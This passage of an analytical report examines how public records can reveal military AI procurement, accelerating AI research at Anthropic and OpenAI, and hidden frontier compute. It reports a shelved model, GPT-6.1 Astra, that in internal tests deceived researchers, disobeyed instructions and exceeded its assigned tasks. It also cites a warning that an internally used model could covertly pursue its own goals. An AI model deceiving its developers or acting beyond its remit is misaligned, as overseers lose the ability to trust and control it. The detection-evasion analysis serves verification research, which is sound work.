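A tender that names a model is more informative than one that asks for "AI", because outsiders can test the model themselves. Reuters saw a dozen tenders from PLA bodies in 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek, and only one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. It also found that private companies had won most of the contracts. Dozens is a tiny number on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day, so the documents are good evidence that some units wanted DeepSeek but weak evidence of adoption across the whole military.

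The requests began soon after DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, in January 2025. By March, a unit in Anhui province wanted a cybersecurity training system that could work with DeepSeek and perform "intelligent attack", according to McFaul and Bresnick in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In August, another unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, extract information and analyse flight paths.

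McFaul and Bresnick also found that a military laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100 chips in May 2025, despite American export controls. They use such requests to argue for tighter controls. The documents support their claim that parts of the PLA want American chips, which Nvidia's chief executive has played down. But 16 chips is a very small order, and McFaul and Bresnick accept that public tenders can't show how many American chips the PLA uses.

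These tenders are strong evidence of what the buyer intends. Confirming a purchase requires an award notice, and confirming that the system works requires someone to see it in use or test it. Claims by sellers and developers are a poor substitute for that. For example, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, but Reuters could not verify this.

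### A civilian warning from a contract change

Purchasing records can also reveal civilian surveillance before it starts. In April 2025 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement added about $30 million to an existing Palantir contract for case-management software. The money was for ImmigrationOS, a platform to help officers choose whom to deport and track who had left the country. The published documents required a prototype by 25 September 2025. Reporters found them within about a week, leaving lawyers, legislators and campaigners roughly five months to respond.

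Someone who watched only for new tenders would have missed this modification. The documents made clear what the software was for and whom it would affect, but not how much of the choosing an algorithm would do.

### Where purchasing records mislead

Buyers use AI labels loosely. Some of the PLA's requests on space targeting were so short that Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics, and they counted the doubtful ones. How a search defines AI can also greatly change the total. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) flagged 1,617 tenders by searching records going back to 2020 for Chinese words for "smart" and "intelligence". Georgetown used a broader definition and found more than 9,000 requests from just two years.

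Framework contracts set terms and a ceiling for later orders, so adding up their ceilings can greatly overstate spending. Maven's first order, for example, was for less than a third of the original $480 million ceiling. Counting award notices can understate purchasing, since Maven's single notice covers five years of orders. Counting the orders themselves is better when the buyer publishes them.

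Buyers also cancel purchases, and suppliers can lose the right to sell. Cheung and Lau identify Shanxi 100 Trust as the winner of one of the biggest PLA contracts for DeepSeek tools. The PLA has barred the company from its procurement for a year because it submitted falsified bidding documents. SecurityWeek describes growing enforcement of the PLA's procurement rules. An analyst should therefore look for a delivery or a later maintenance contract before treating an award as a system in service.

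Finally, the records can disappear. Probasco and colleagues quote PLA requests without citing them, partly because the documents are no longer online, so readers have to trust the quotations or contact the researchers. Chinese authorities have also punished careless handling of such material. Global Times (2024) reports a case against a tendering company that forwarded procurement announcements over WeChat and stored classified documents on ordinary computers. If the number of public AI notices falls, the PLA may be buying less AI or publishing less about it. As with job postings, saved copies and a count of all notices help show which.

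## Using company filings and safety disclosures

Government contracts reveal little about automated AI research, since a developer can do it without an outside customer. Most of the public evidence about that hazard comes from developers' share-offering documents, safety reports and calls with investors. The weight these sources deserve depends partly on who would suffer if a statement were false.

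### Who answers for a false statement

| Disclosure | What compels it | Who answers for a false statement | Age of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospectus for a share offering | US Securities Act | The company, its directors, everyone who signed, and the banks that sell the shares | Up to about four and a half months for the accounts; often weeks for other figures |
| Annual report | US Securities Exchange Act | The company, and the executives who certify the report | About 2 to 14 months |
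| Safety framework and model reports | California's SB 53 | The developer; penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Model reports are due by the day of release |
| Documents on general-purpose models | EU AI Act | The developer; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Most go to regulators, so the public may never see them |
| Voluntary safety or research report | The company's own policy, if anything | The company, if the statement breaks a general law on fraud or SB 53 | Usually weeks |
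| Earnings call | Custom | The company and the speaker, if they mislead investors knowingly or recklessly | Weeks |

Liability is strictest for a prospectus. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can sue over a materially false statement without proving that anyone meant to mislead them. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company can't. This liability begins only when the registration takes effect. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the main document for its share offering, states on its cover that its contents are incomplete and may change, and that the SEC has not ruled on their accuracy. The threat of lawsuits is therefore a better reason to believe a filing than the SEC's involvement.

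A 1995 law shields companies from many lawsuits over forecasts if they add meaningful warnings. The law covers earnings calls but not initial public offerings, so an executive who says "we expect" on a call usually faces less legal risk than a company that writes the same words in its first prospectus.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, including in voluntary reports, but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. It also lets developers redact trade secrets. Large developers must regularly send California officials summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but the public can't read them. In the EU, a developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks when a model passes the computing threshold for systemic risk, and must publish a summary of its training data,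 but the more revealing technical documents likewise go to regulators, not the public.

Companies can also delay publishing a prospectus. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft to the SEC, and the public version appeared on 26 October, 147 days later. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company must release its prospectus and every earlier draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. An analyst can therefore compare the October text with the confidential draft.

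### Purchase commitments as a view of later years

Under accounting rules, companies usually keep purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy something later, off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers, and leases off it until the rent begins. Both appear in the notes to the accounts, so analysts can find spending there before it happens. For example, Meta's lease on Hyperion, a huge data centre in Louisiana, starts in 2029. The Chinese news site iFeng (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal analysis, reports an initial commitment of about $12.3 billion for four years, with options to extend to 20 years.

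By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to spend more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). iFeng divides the total into $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Not all of this is for AI, since Meta's figure includes consumer hardware and Alphabet's and Amazon's include content licences. The count leaves out existing leases and debts, and Microsoft's purchase figures were four months old.

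Long leases make the total look more immediate than it is. Nearly half of Meta's roughly $800 billion is for data-centre leases that have not begun, some of which run for 30 years. If Meta paid $400 billion evenly over 30 years, it would pay about $13 billion a year.

Growth in the total is also easy to overstate, because the two counts cover different companies. Bloomberg's July count, nearly $2.4 trillion according to Wallstreetcn, covered only four companies and left out Oracle, so comparing it with the later total makes commitments seem to have risen by a third in three months. Over the same period, Alphabet's commitments rose by at least 11%, from $902 billion to more than $1 trillion, and Meta's by roughly 14%, which is still very fast.

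A supplier's filing can reveal a customer's plans. Your AI Reference (2026), citing CNBC, reports that SpaceX's prospectus disclosed Anthropic's $1.25-billion-a-month contract for computing capacity. The prospectus became public on 20 May, five months before Anthropic published its own. The contract runs to May 2029 and would cost Anthropic about $45 billion over three years, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice, so the firm commitment is closer to $4 billion.

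Huxiu puts the total computing commitments in Anthropic's October filing at more than $530 billion over eight to ten years, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts them at roughly $800 billion. The two estimates probably include different contracts. Even the lower figure, spread over ten years, is $53 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue of about $46 billion. Managers who sign such contracts must expect revenue to keep growing quickly. They could be wrong, and the commitments do not show how much of the computing will go to research.

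### Comparing versions of the same filing

Most of a prospectus is standard wording that lawyers copy from one offering to the next, which makes the changes between versions more informative than any single version. An analyst can find them as follows:

1. Download every version from EDGAR, the SEC's public database, and run a text comparison.
2. Set aside routine changes, such as share prices and the names of banks.
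3. Search for each new sentence in other companies' filings. If many of them use it, it is probably a standard warning.
4. Look among the remaining changes for new numbers and dates, for "may" turning into "has", and for deleted sentences.

Anthropic filed three public versions of its prospectus in about two weeks. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared what they said about AI speeding up the company's research:

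| Version | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It "may not identify" a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

The October sentence is close to a standard warning, since almost any company might fail to notice a problem in time. In the November version, Anthropic admits that this had already happened. American courts have found that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has materialised, so lawyers have good reason to make such a change. On 10 November Anthropic also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, a deletion that someone reading only the new text would have missed.

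An analyst who ran this comparison on 2 November would have had eight days' warning before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, compared with four days for someone who relied on Cotra's article of 6 November.

### Anthropic's disclosures, from February to November

Anthropic had been reporting on automated research for months before it filed to sell shares. Its voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for regular risk reports and outside reviews of them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research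 substantially before fully automating it.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, which also read the private version, calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the private version that the overall factor could plausibly exceed two, but thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

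METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. METR therefore objected mainly to the public wording, which it thought understated the acceleration. "Less than two" correctly describes 1.97, but many readers would have imagined a figure closer to 1.5.

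In the October filing, Anthropic said that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. According to an Infobae report that month, the company also said that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Neither figure measures the pace of research, because a researcher might have Claude write all the code and still spend most of the week deciding which experiment to run.

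The growth in code is also hard to interpret. METR researcher Kwa (2026) cites an earlier Anthropic figure for the second quarter that was only eight times the 2021 to 2024 level. It's hard to believe that useful output rose more than fivefold in one quarter. Anthropic may have changed whom or what it counted, or Claude may have started writing much longer code.

METR's main assessment, published on 5 November, was a more direct attempt to measure the pace. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

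METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The published evidence came largely from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Progress on that index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and a calculation that included models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

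These ranges are so wide that readers can't tell from the public evidence alone whether Anthropic had doubled its pace. Anthropic may have redacted much of the more persuasive evidence. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers can at least learn how incomplete the published case is.

The amended filing came five days later. Under Anthropic's policy, the company can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost. In the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that model did not seem close to this. The other is the doubled pace of progress that Cotra described. The doubling can be observed or expected, but even faster progress must also seem likely to follow. Anthropic relied on an expected doubling, so it could consistently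 say that the company had met the threshold while its newest model, taken alone, had not.

Counting expectations makes sense for early warning, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already done. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and its forecasts for those models were among the evidence it did not let METR publish.

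### What outsiders could have worked out sooner

Outsiders could have suspected much of this before November. On 8 July, Kwa used the eightfold increase in code to estimate how much more each researcher was getting done, and every economic model he tried gave more than twice as much. He assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, which may well be wrong, and other METR staff disagreed with his conclusion. Anthropic's policy also states that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the pace of progress, since a more productive team can still have to wait for chips.

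Anthropic's safety documents for new models were probably the best early evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its document for Claude Opus 5.5. The estimate in the document for a Haiku model was about 1.7, and adding unreleased models to the data raised it to about 1.9. With only the released models, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at its old pace.

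Revenue was a less helpful signal. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading developers grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate early in 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. Anthropic was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the combined growth rate would have risen even if neither company sped up.

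An outsider in early October could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was progressing at least one and a half times as fast as before, but not how much of the speed-up came from AI. Epoch AI had found that an earlier acceleration across the field seemed to be driven by a shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and human researchers can produce such a shift on their own. Data on computing capacity and job postings would not have shown AI's contribution either. Even well-informed people underestimated the change. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

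### OpenAI's figures on its own research

OpenAI voluntarily published similar information in *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026). The report tracks research inputs such as the use of AI agents, how researchers spend their time, and outputs including code, experiments and OpenAI's own version of the capabilities index.

OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. These figures are more informative than Anthropic's 90% because they include failures and separate different kinds of work. They show that agents are much closer to automating the monitoring involved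 in research than the engineering.

The doubling since March is harder to interpret, because OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to hand over. If they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, the success rate would rise without any improvement in the agents. If they began handing over harder tasks instead, the rate would understate the improvement.

Spending is a useful check because a company is unlikely to use this much computing just to look good in a report. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, and the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. But the median is calculated at list prices, which OpenAI does not pay for its own models. Heavy use also shows only that researchers find the agents worth using, not that research is going faster.

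The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI measure different things, so they cannot be used to determine which company has automated more of its research. Claude could write 90% of a company's code while people still direct every task, whereas OpenAI's 46% counts only tasks that agents finished alone. OpenAI published more detail than Anthropic allowed METR to publish, but OpenAI also chose what to measure.

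### Reasons to boast and reasons to be careful

A company selling shares wants to look capable, and some founders have allegedly lied about their AI to do so. The company also wants to look safe, while its lawyers want it to mention anything that could later lead to a lawsuit, so its filings tend to list many dangers in mild language. Huxiu counts nine safety-related risks in Anthropic's October filing, six of them about the AI itself, including weapons development, cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). The list is poor evidence that any of these is likely, because a careful lawyer would include them anyway.

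Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down the danger considerably and mentions the risk to humanity's survival only briefly. He also reads it as making recursive self-improvement the core of the company's business plan and warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, the business plan is better evidence than the list of risks, because it shows what Anthropic is trying to build.

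The statement about the threshold is hard to weigh because it advertises fast progress to investors while admitting a danger, so it could support a suspicion of either exaggeration or understatement. METR's assessment is stronger evidence that research has sped up, although METR relied on Anthropic for access. The admission of 2 November is easier to trust, since few investors would be pleased to learn that a company had failed to notice its own research accelerating.

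Anthropic's risk reports seem to have been too reassuring. METR found the February conclusion poorly supported and thought the August wording understated the acceleration. Two reports from one company don't establish a general bias, but they are reason enough to read a phrase such as "less than a factor of two" as compatible with any number up to two, and to ask the company for its central estimate and range. METR's reviews each took roughly three months to appear, so an analyst who waits for an outside review of the next report may not see it until the company has released another model.

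## What secretive frontier work leaves out of the record

Readers could at least tell from Anthropic's redactions that METR had seen something they could not. Most gaps in the record are unmarked. If a search finds nothing, the developer may have done nothing, or it may have done work that nobody outside needed to record. The record may also be late, or someone may be withholding it.

### Why a record can be missing

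Some work needs nothing from outsiders, such as testing a new training method on chips the company already has. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips, or around 10²¹ operations. One eight-chip server running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed could do that many operations in about four days. Buying one server doesn't require a building permit or a new power connection.

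A company can also move chips from serving customers to research without telling anyone, or use a finished model only internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on such internal use, warns especially about companies that use their best models to automate AI research. If one of those models covertly pursued its own goals, the company might not notice, and outsiders would be even less likely to.

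Some records become public too late to serve as early signals, as patent applications usually do. Others are withheld through redactions, secrecy orders or confidential deals to rent computing power.

The remedy for a missing record depends on why it is missing. If the record is late, an analyst can wait for it or find a faster source. If someone is withholding it, a law, a lawsuit or a leak may bring it out. If the work never produced a record, the analyst needs accounts from people who took part in it, or an inspector on the site.

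### DeepSeek before January 2025

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day, so investors at least had not expected it. The table includes only what outsiders could have known before the release.

| Source | What was public | Use as a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and models | DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024, a preview of R1 in November, V3 and its technical report in December | Strong |
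| Known chips | About 10,000 older A100s in one cluster; 2,048 H800s for training V3 | Good as a minimum; the total was in dispute |
| Outside funding | None; the hedge fund High-Flyer paid | No round for a database to record |
| Job postings | Open recruitment, mostly of recent graduates by the founder's account | Weak; many start-ups do the same |
| Patents | Hardly anything could have been published yet | Almost none |
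| Government tenders | The known military requests for its models began after R1 | None |
| Securities filings | Neither DeepSeek nor High-Flyer had listed shares | None |

The patent row follows from the calendar. High-Flyer set up DeepSeek as a separate company on 17 July 2023, and China, like the United States, normally publishes applications after 18 months. An application filed on the company's first day would have come out on 17 January 2025, three days before R1. (Applicants in China can ask for earlier publication, and High-Flyer could have filed something before 2023.)

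The strongest evidence about DeepSeek's progress was public. V2 was so cheap to use that it started a price war among Chinese developers. The preview of R1 appeared on 20 November 2024, with mathematics scores close to those of OpenAI's o1-preview, released ten weeks earlier. V3's technical report, published on 26 December, gave the number of chips used and put the cost of the training run at about $5.6 million. Anyone who took the R1 preview seriously had two months to prepare before the full release in January 2025.

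Some people did take it seriously. In November ChinaTalk published a translated interview in which the founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Officials seem to have focused on the contest between countries. The same month, USCC's *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter from a commission that advises Congress, judged that China was having "mixed success" in AI and that the United States led in both models and total computing power. That was a fair comparison of the two countries, but it didn't help identify a single company that could get close to the frontier with a small share of China's chips.

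DeepSeek stands out more in hindsight than it did at the time. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) counts 130 notable Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024. An analyst who flagged every promising one would have raised many false alarms.

The size of DeepSeek's chip stock and the recipe for R1 really were hidden. The analyst Dylan Patel claimed in November 2024 that the company had more than 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, but outsiders could not check this. DeepSeek had published one of R1's main algorithms in a paper on mathematics in February 2024, but outsiders could not have known how well it would work on a model as large as V3.

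Satellite images would probably not have helped either. At about 1.6 kilowatts per chip with cooling, a figure used in recent work on electricity monitoring, the 2,048 chips used to train V3 would have drawn roughly 3.3 MW. Unless the site held many more chips, it would have been well below the size at which researchers can reliably identify a data centre in such images.

For DeepSeek, the usual ranking of sources by usefulness was reversed. Patents, funding rounds, tenders and filings contained almost no information, and the best source available was research papers of the kind American developers have stopped writing. Observers went wrong mostly by paying too little attention to those papers.

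### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI was getting plenty of attention in September 2026, when it was releasing new models almost weekly. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September the company confirmed that, for safety reasons, it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had been planning to launch it in October.

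Probably none of the records in the earlier sections could have revealed this. A patent application would have come too late, and a developer would buy the same data-centre chillers and advertise the same model-testing jobs whether or not its model was honest.

Safety law comes closest to putting secretive work on record, but California's SB 53 requires a model report only at release, so a company that shelves a model never has to publish one. Developers must also tell state officials about some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but this doesn't cover tests designed to provoke deception, and the public can't read the individual reports.

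Without press coverage, the first public trace might have been a missing version number. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. A reader who noticed that there was no 6.1 could have thought of many innocent explanations.

How much warning the news gave depends on the end date. Measured against the October launch, it was between three days and about a month, though by then OpenAI had already cancelled. For someone worried about what the model might do inside OpenAI, the relevant date was the first day of testing, and the news came after that.

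The Journal presumably learned of the failure from people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists spies, unintentional leaks, whistleblowers and interviews among the more practical ways to uncover secret AI work, and rates their feasibility as high. People may become a weaker source, though. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that if AI systems do most of the research, a company could run a large project with few people who know enough to leak it, rather than hundreds. That seems right, but in autumn 2026 companies still had plenty of staff who knew what their models were doing.

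### What Flyorov concluded from missing papers

Missing publications can occasionally be evidence of secret work. In 1940, the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by anything. By 1942, Flyorov was a lieutenant in the Red Army. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume. The army released him in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western project.

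The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* complicates the story. Flyorov had already been pressing for the work to continue, and had sent his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. He wrote to Stalin when Kurchatov did not answer, and it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Flyorov's inference was correct, but it may not have restarted the Soviet programme. He also already believed that a bomb was possible, so he needed little persuading when he noticed the silence.

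The inference worked because there had been a steady flow of papers to miss. Suppose that a field normally produces λ papers over some period, each independent of the others. The probability of seeing none by chance is:

*P(no papers) = e^(−λ)*

If λ papers are expected in a period and appear independently, the chance of seeing none is e^−λ. If a secret project would certainly stop every paper, the likelihood ratio of the silence is therefore e^λ. Chance alone would produce silence in about one period in 22,000 if ten papers were expected, but in 37% of periods if one were, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 2.7. Real papers come in clusters, so the true ratio for ten would be much lower, but still large.

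The silence also has to be hard to explain in other ways. War can empty laboratories and delay the post. But the journals were still appearing, and what Flyorov missed in them was one subject, on which physicists in several countries had published a number of papers in 1939 and 1940. (People also remember Flyorov because he was right. Nobody tells stories about the lieutenant who saw a gap in a journal and was wrong.)

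A lack of papers is a useful signal only when a company would be expected to publish, and the leading American AI companies mostly no longer meet that condition. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recalls that OpenAI published the architecture, training recipe and data of GPT-3 in 2020, and that Google published detailed findings on how performance grows with scale in 2022. If the companies had suddenly stopped publishing such work then, the change would have been informative. OpenAI is now expected to publish almost no such papers, so another year without one is hardly evidence. Gaps in publication are still useful signals for a developer that publishes regularly, as DeepSeek did in 2024. If such a company stopped publishing on one subject but continued on others, an analyst should ask why.

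Patents are a weaker signal. Anthropic files about seven US applications a year across all subjects, so it can't be expected to file even one on a particular training method. A gap in filings would also take 18 months to show, because applications usually aren't published until then.

Hiring data comes closest to Flyorov's journals in volume, since the largest developers list hundreds of openings and an analyst could see a whole category vanish within weeks. But a disappearance, like OpenAI's handful of research openings, could have many ordinary explanations. It is a reason to ask questions, but as evidence of secret work it probably has a likelihood ratio closer to two than to twenty.

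Nuclear inspectors still use a version of Flyorov's method. Scher notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency systematically collects scientific literature for its safeguards work, and thinks the practice would carry over to AI. But Scher expects secret AI research to be harder to find than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only ingredients with much of a physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips.

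### Could anyone hide a frontier project?

People who study whether a secret project would be found disagree, partly because they have different projects in mind. Those who think it would be found usually imagine a very large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, and that only about 500 data centres in the world exceed 10 MW. The second figure dates from 2023, when the underlying range was 335 to 1,325, and more data centres have been built since.

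Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, the cooling equipment starts to look like that of a hospital or a hotel. The satellite evidence for the 10 MW limit comes from one test of an image classifier, which found every site above 10 MW and missed the four below it. The largest of those four had a capacity of 3.2 MW, so the method could begin to fail anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW.

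Koopmanschap and Barten accept that deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though they expect the upper end to be difficult. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise expects inspectors to struggle with well-hidden sites with strong security.

Koopmanschap and Barten get their upper limit by counting chips instead of buildings. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which leaves roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a very loose upper limit on how many chips one hidden project could have.

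Chip smuggling can leave large gaps in the public record. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000. If the median is right, more than half of the smuggled capacity left no public evidence. Smuggled chips are not necessarily part of a secret project, and most may be running ordinary chatbots.

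Better access to power-use data would make small sites easier to detect. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, considers a developer that spreads a run over many groups of chips, some as small as 16 H100s. A group that size draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households. Few ordinary businesses use power so steadily. Of 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor (average demand divided by peak demand) above 0.9.

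Those six buildings matter more than they seem to because about 492,000 American commercial buildings use that much power. If the measured sample is typical, an alarm set at 0.9 would wrongly flag about 3,700 of them, while a national model that Parshall also uses implies about eight. The measured sample was a convenience sample, so the true number could be near either estimate. A government could manage even 3,700 visits.

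This sort of search has a precedent in British Columbia, where the electricity company compared readings from different points on its network to find cannabis farms that were stealing power, and cut the annual theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each farm drew 20 to 40 kilowatts. For deliberately disguised sites, Parshall estimates how many physical inspections would be needed, but does not promise direct detection. In many scenarios the number is similar to the roughly 30,000 inspections that American workplace-safety inspectors carry out each year.

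All of this assumes a government with meter data and the legal power to inspect, and it leaves aside power generated off the grid. An outside analyst has neither the data nor the legal power, but can still use Parshall's calculation for a large run. Training with 10²⁷ operations in two years would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 MW. That chip count is consistent with the assumptions used earlier for the 100 MW building, which were 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed. In 16-bit arithmetic, the run would take about 40,000 chips.

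The most confident estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that the United States and China could together trace 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The estimate assumes a deal in which both countries open chip makers' customer records and admit each other's auditors, and there is little reason to expect 98.5% without one.

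Even 1.5% is a substantial amount of computing. It would be about 257,000 of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, enough for a run of about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days on the same assumptions as before. The claim that this is safe therefore depends on the secret project falling behind everyone else and on better methods not leaking to it.

The main counterargument is that if better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations each year, a project that is easy to see now will eventually be small enough to miss. Parshall cites a current improvement rate of about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need only 10,000, about the limit of satellite detection, in a little over two years. If a treaty slowed improvement to 50% a year, the same reduction would take between five and six years.

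Scher's eight-chip figure makes the sceptics' case about the research itself look stronger than it is. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, as Scher acknowledges, and some of the most important innovations show their full benefit only at scale. A secret laboratory could find a promising method on one server, but it would need many more chips to learn how well the method works at scale.

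On this evidence, a secret site with hundreds of thousands of chips is unlikely to go unnoticed for long, but it is nearly impossible to rule out secret research on a few servers. It is harder to say whether projects between these sizes would be noticed. The hardest case is probably a developer that rents chips in a well-known data center, because there is no secret site for anyone to find.

### When developers know they are being watched

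Companies may change what they record once they learn who reads it, but there is little direct evidence of this so far. According to remio, a software vendor's blog, the data-centre builder Applied Digital refused to say where in the American South it was building a 430 MW site because it feared opposition from neighbours, so this was not really a response to analysts. Such a refusal also achieves little at that size. The site is more than 40 times the minimum size that satellites can detect, and analysts will sooner or later find it by its cooling equipment.

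Companies are most likely to change the records they write freely, such as job descriptions and voluntary research reports. These could become vaguer, or more flattering if the company decides that investors are reading them too. Permits, suppliers' filings and satellite images should change less, because somebody else produces them or a law fixes their contents. Vagueness would also hurt the company's hiring, since blander job titles would attract worse applicants.

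An analyst with dated copies of careers pages could test whether developers reacted to Epoch AI's March study of their job postings. If the four Western developers' postings lost detail in the following months, and those of similar companies outside the study did not, the developers were probably responding to the scrutiny. If all the companies' postings lost detail, recruitment software or fashion is the more likely cause. A likelihood ratio calculated from postings written before anyone was studying them will probably be too high for postings written since.

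## Combining the signals and deciding when to raise an alarm

Most of the records in the earlier sections are weak evidence on their own, so an analyst has to combine several of them into one estimate. The arithmetic is simplest with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

*odds after the evidence = odds before × the likelihood ratio of each record*

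*probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)*

### An invented developer

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a developer is preparing a hazardous capability at 5%, or odds of about 0.053. The analyst then finds job postings that fit the suspicion and a large new data centre, but no relevant patent applications. The percentages here are invented.

| What the analyst finds | Probability if the suspicion is right | Probability if it is wrong | Likelihood ratio |
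|---|---|---|---|
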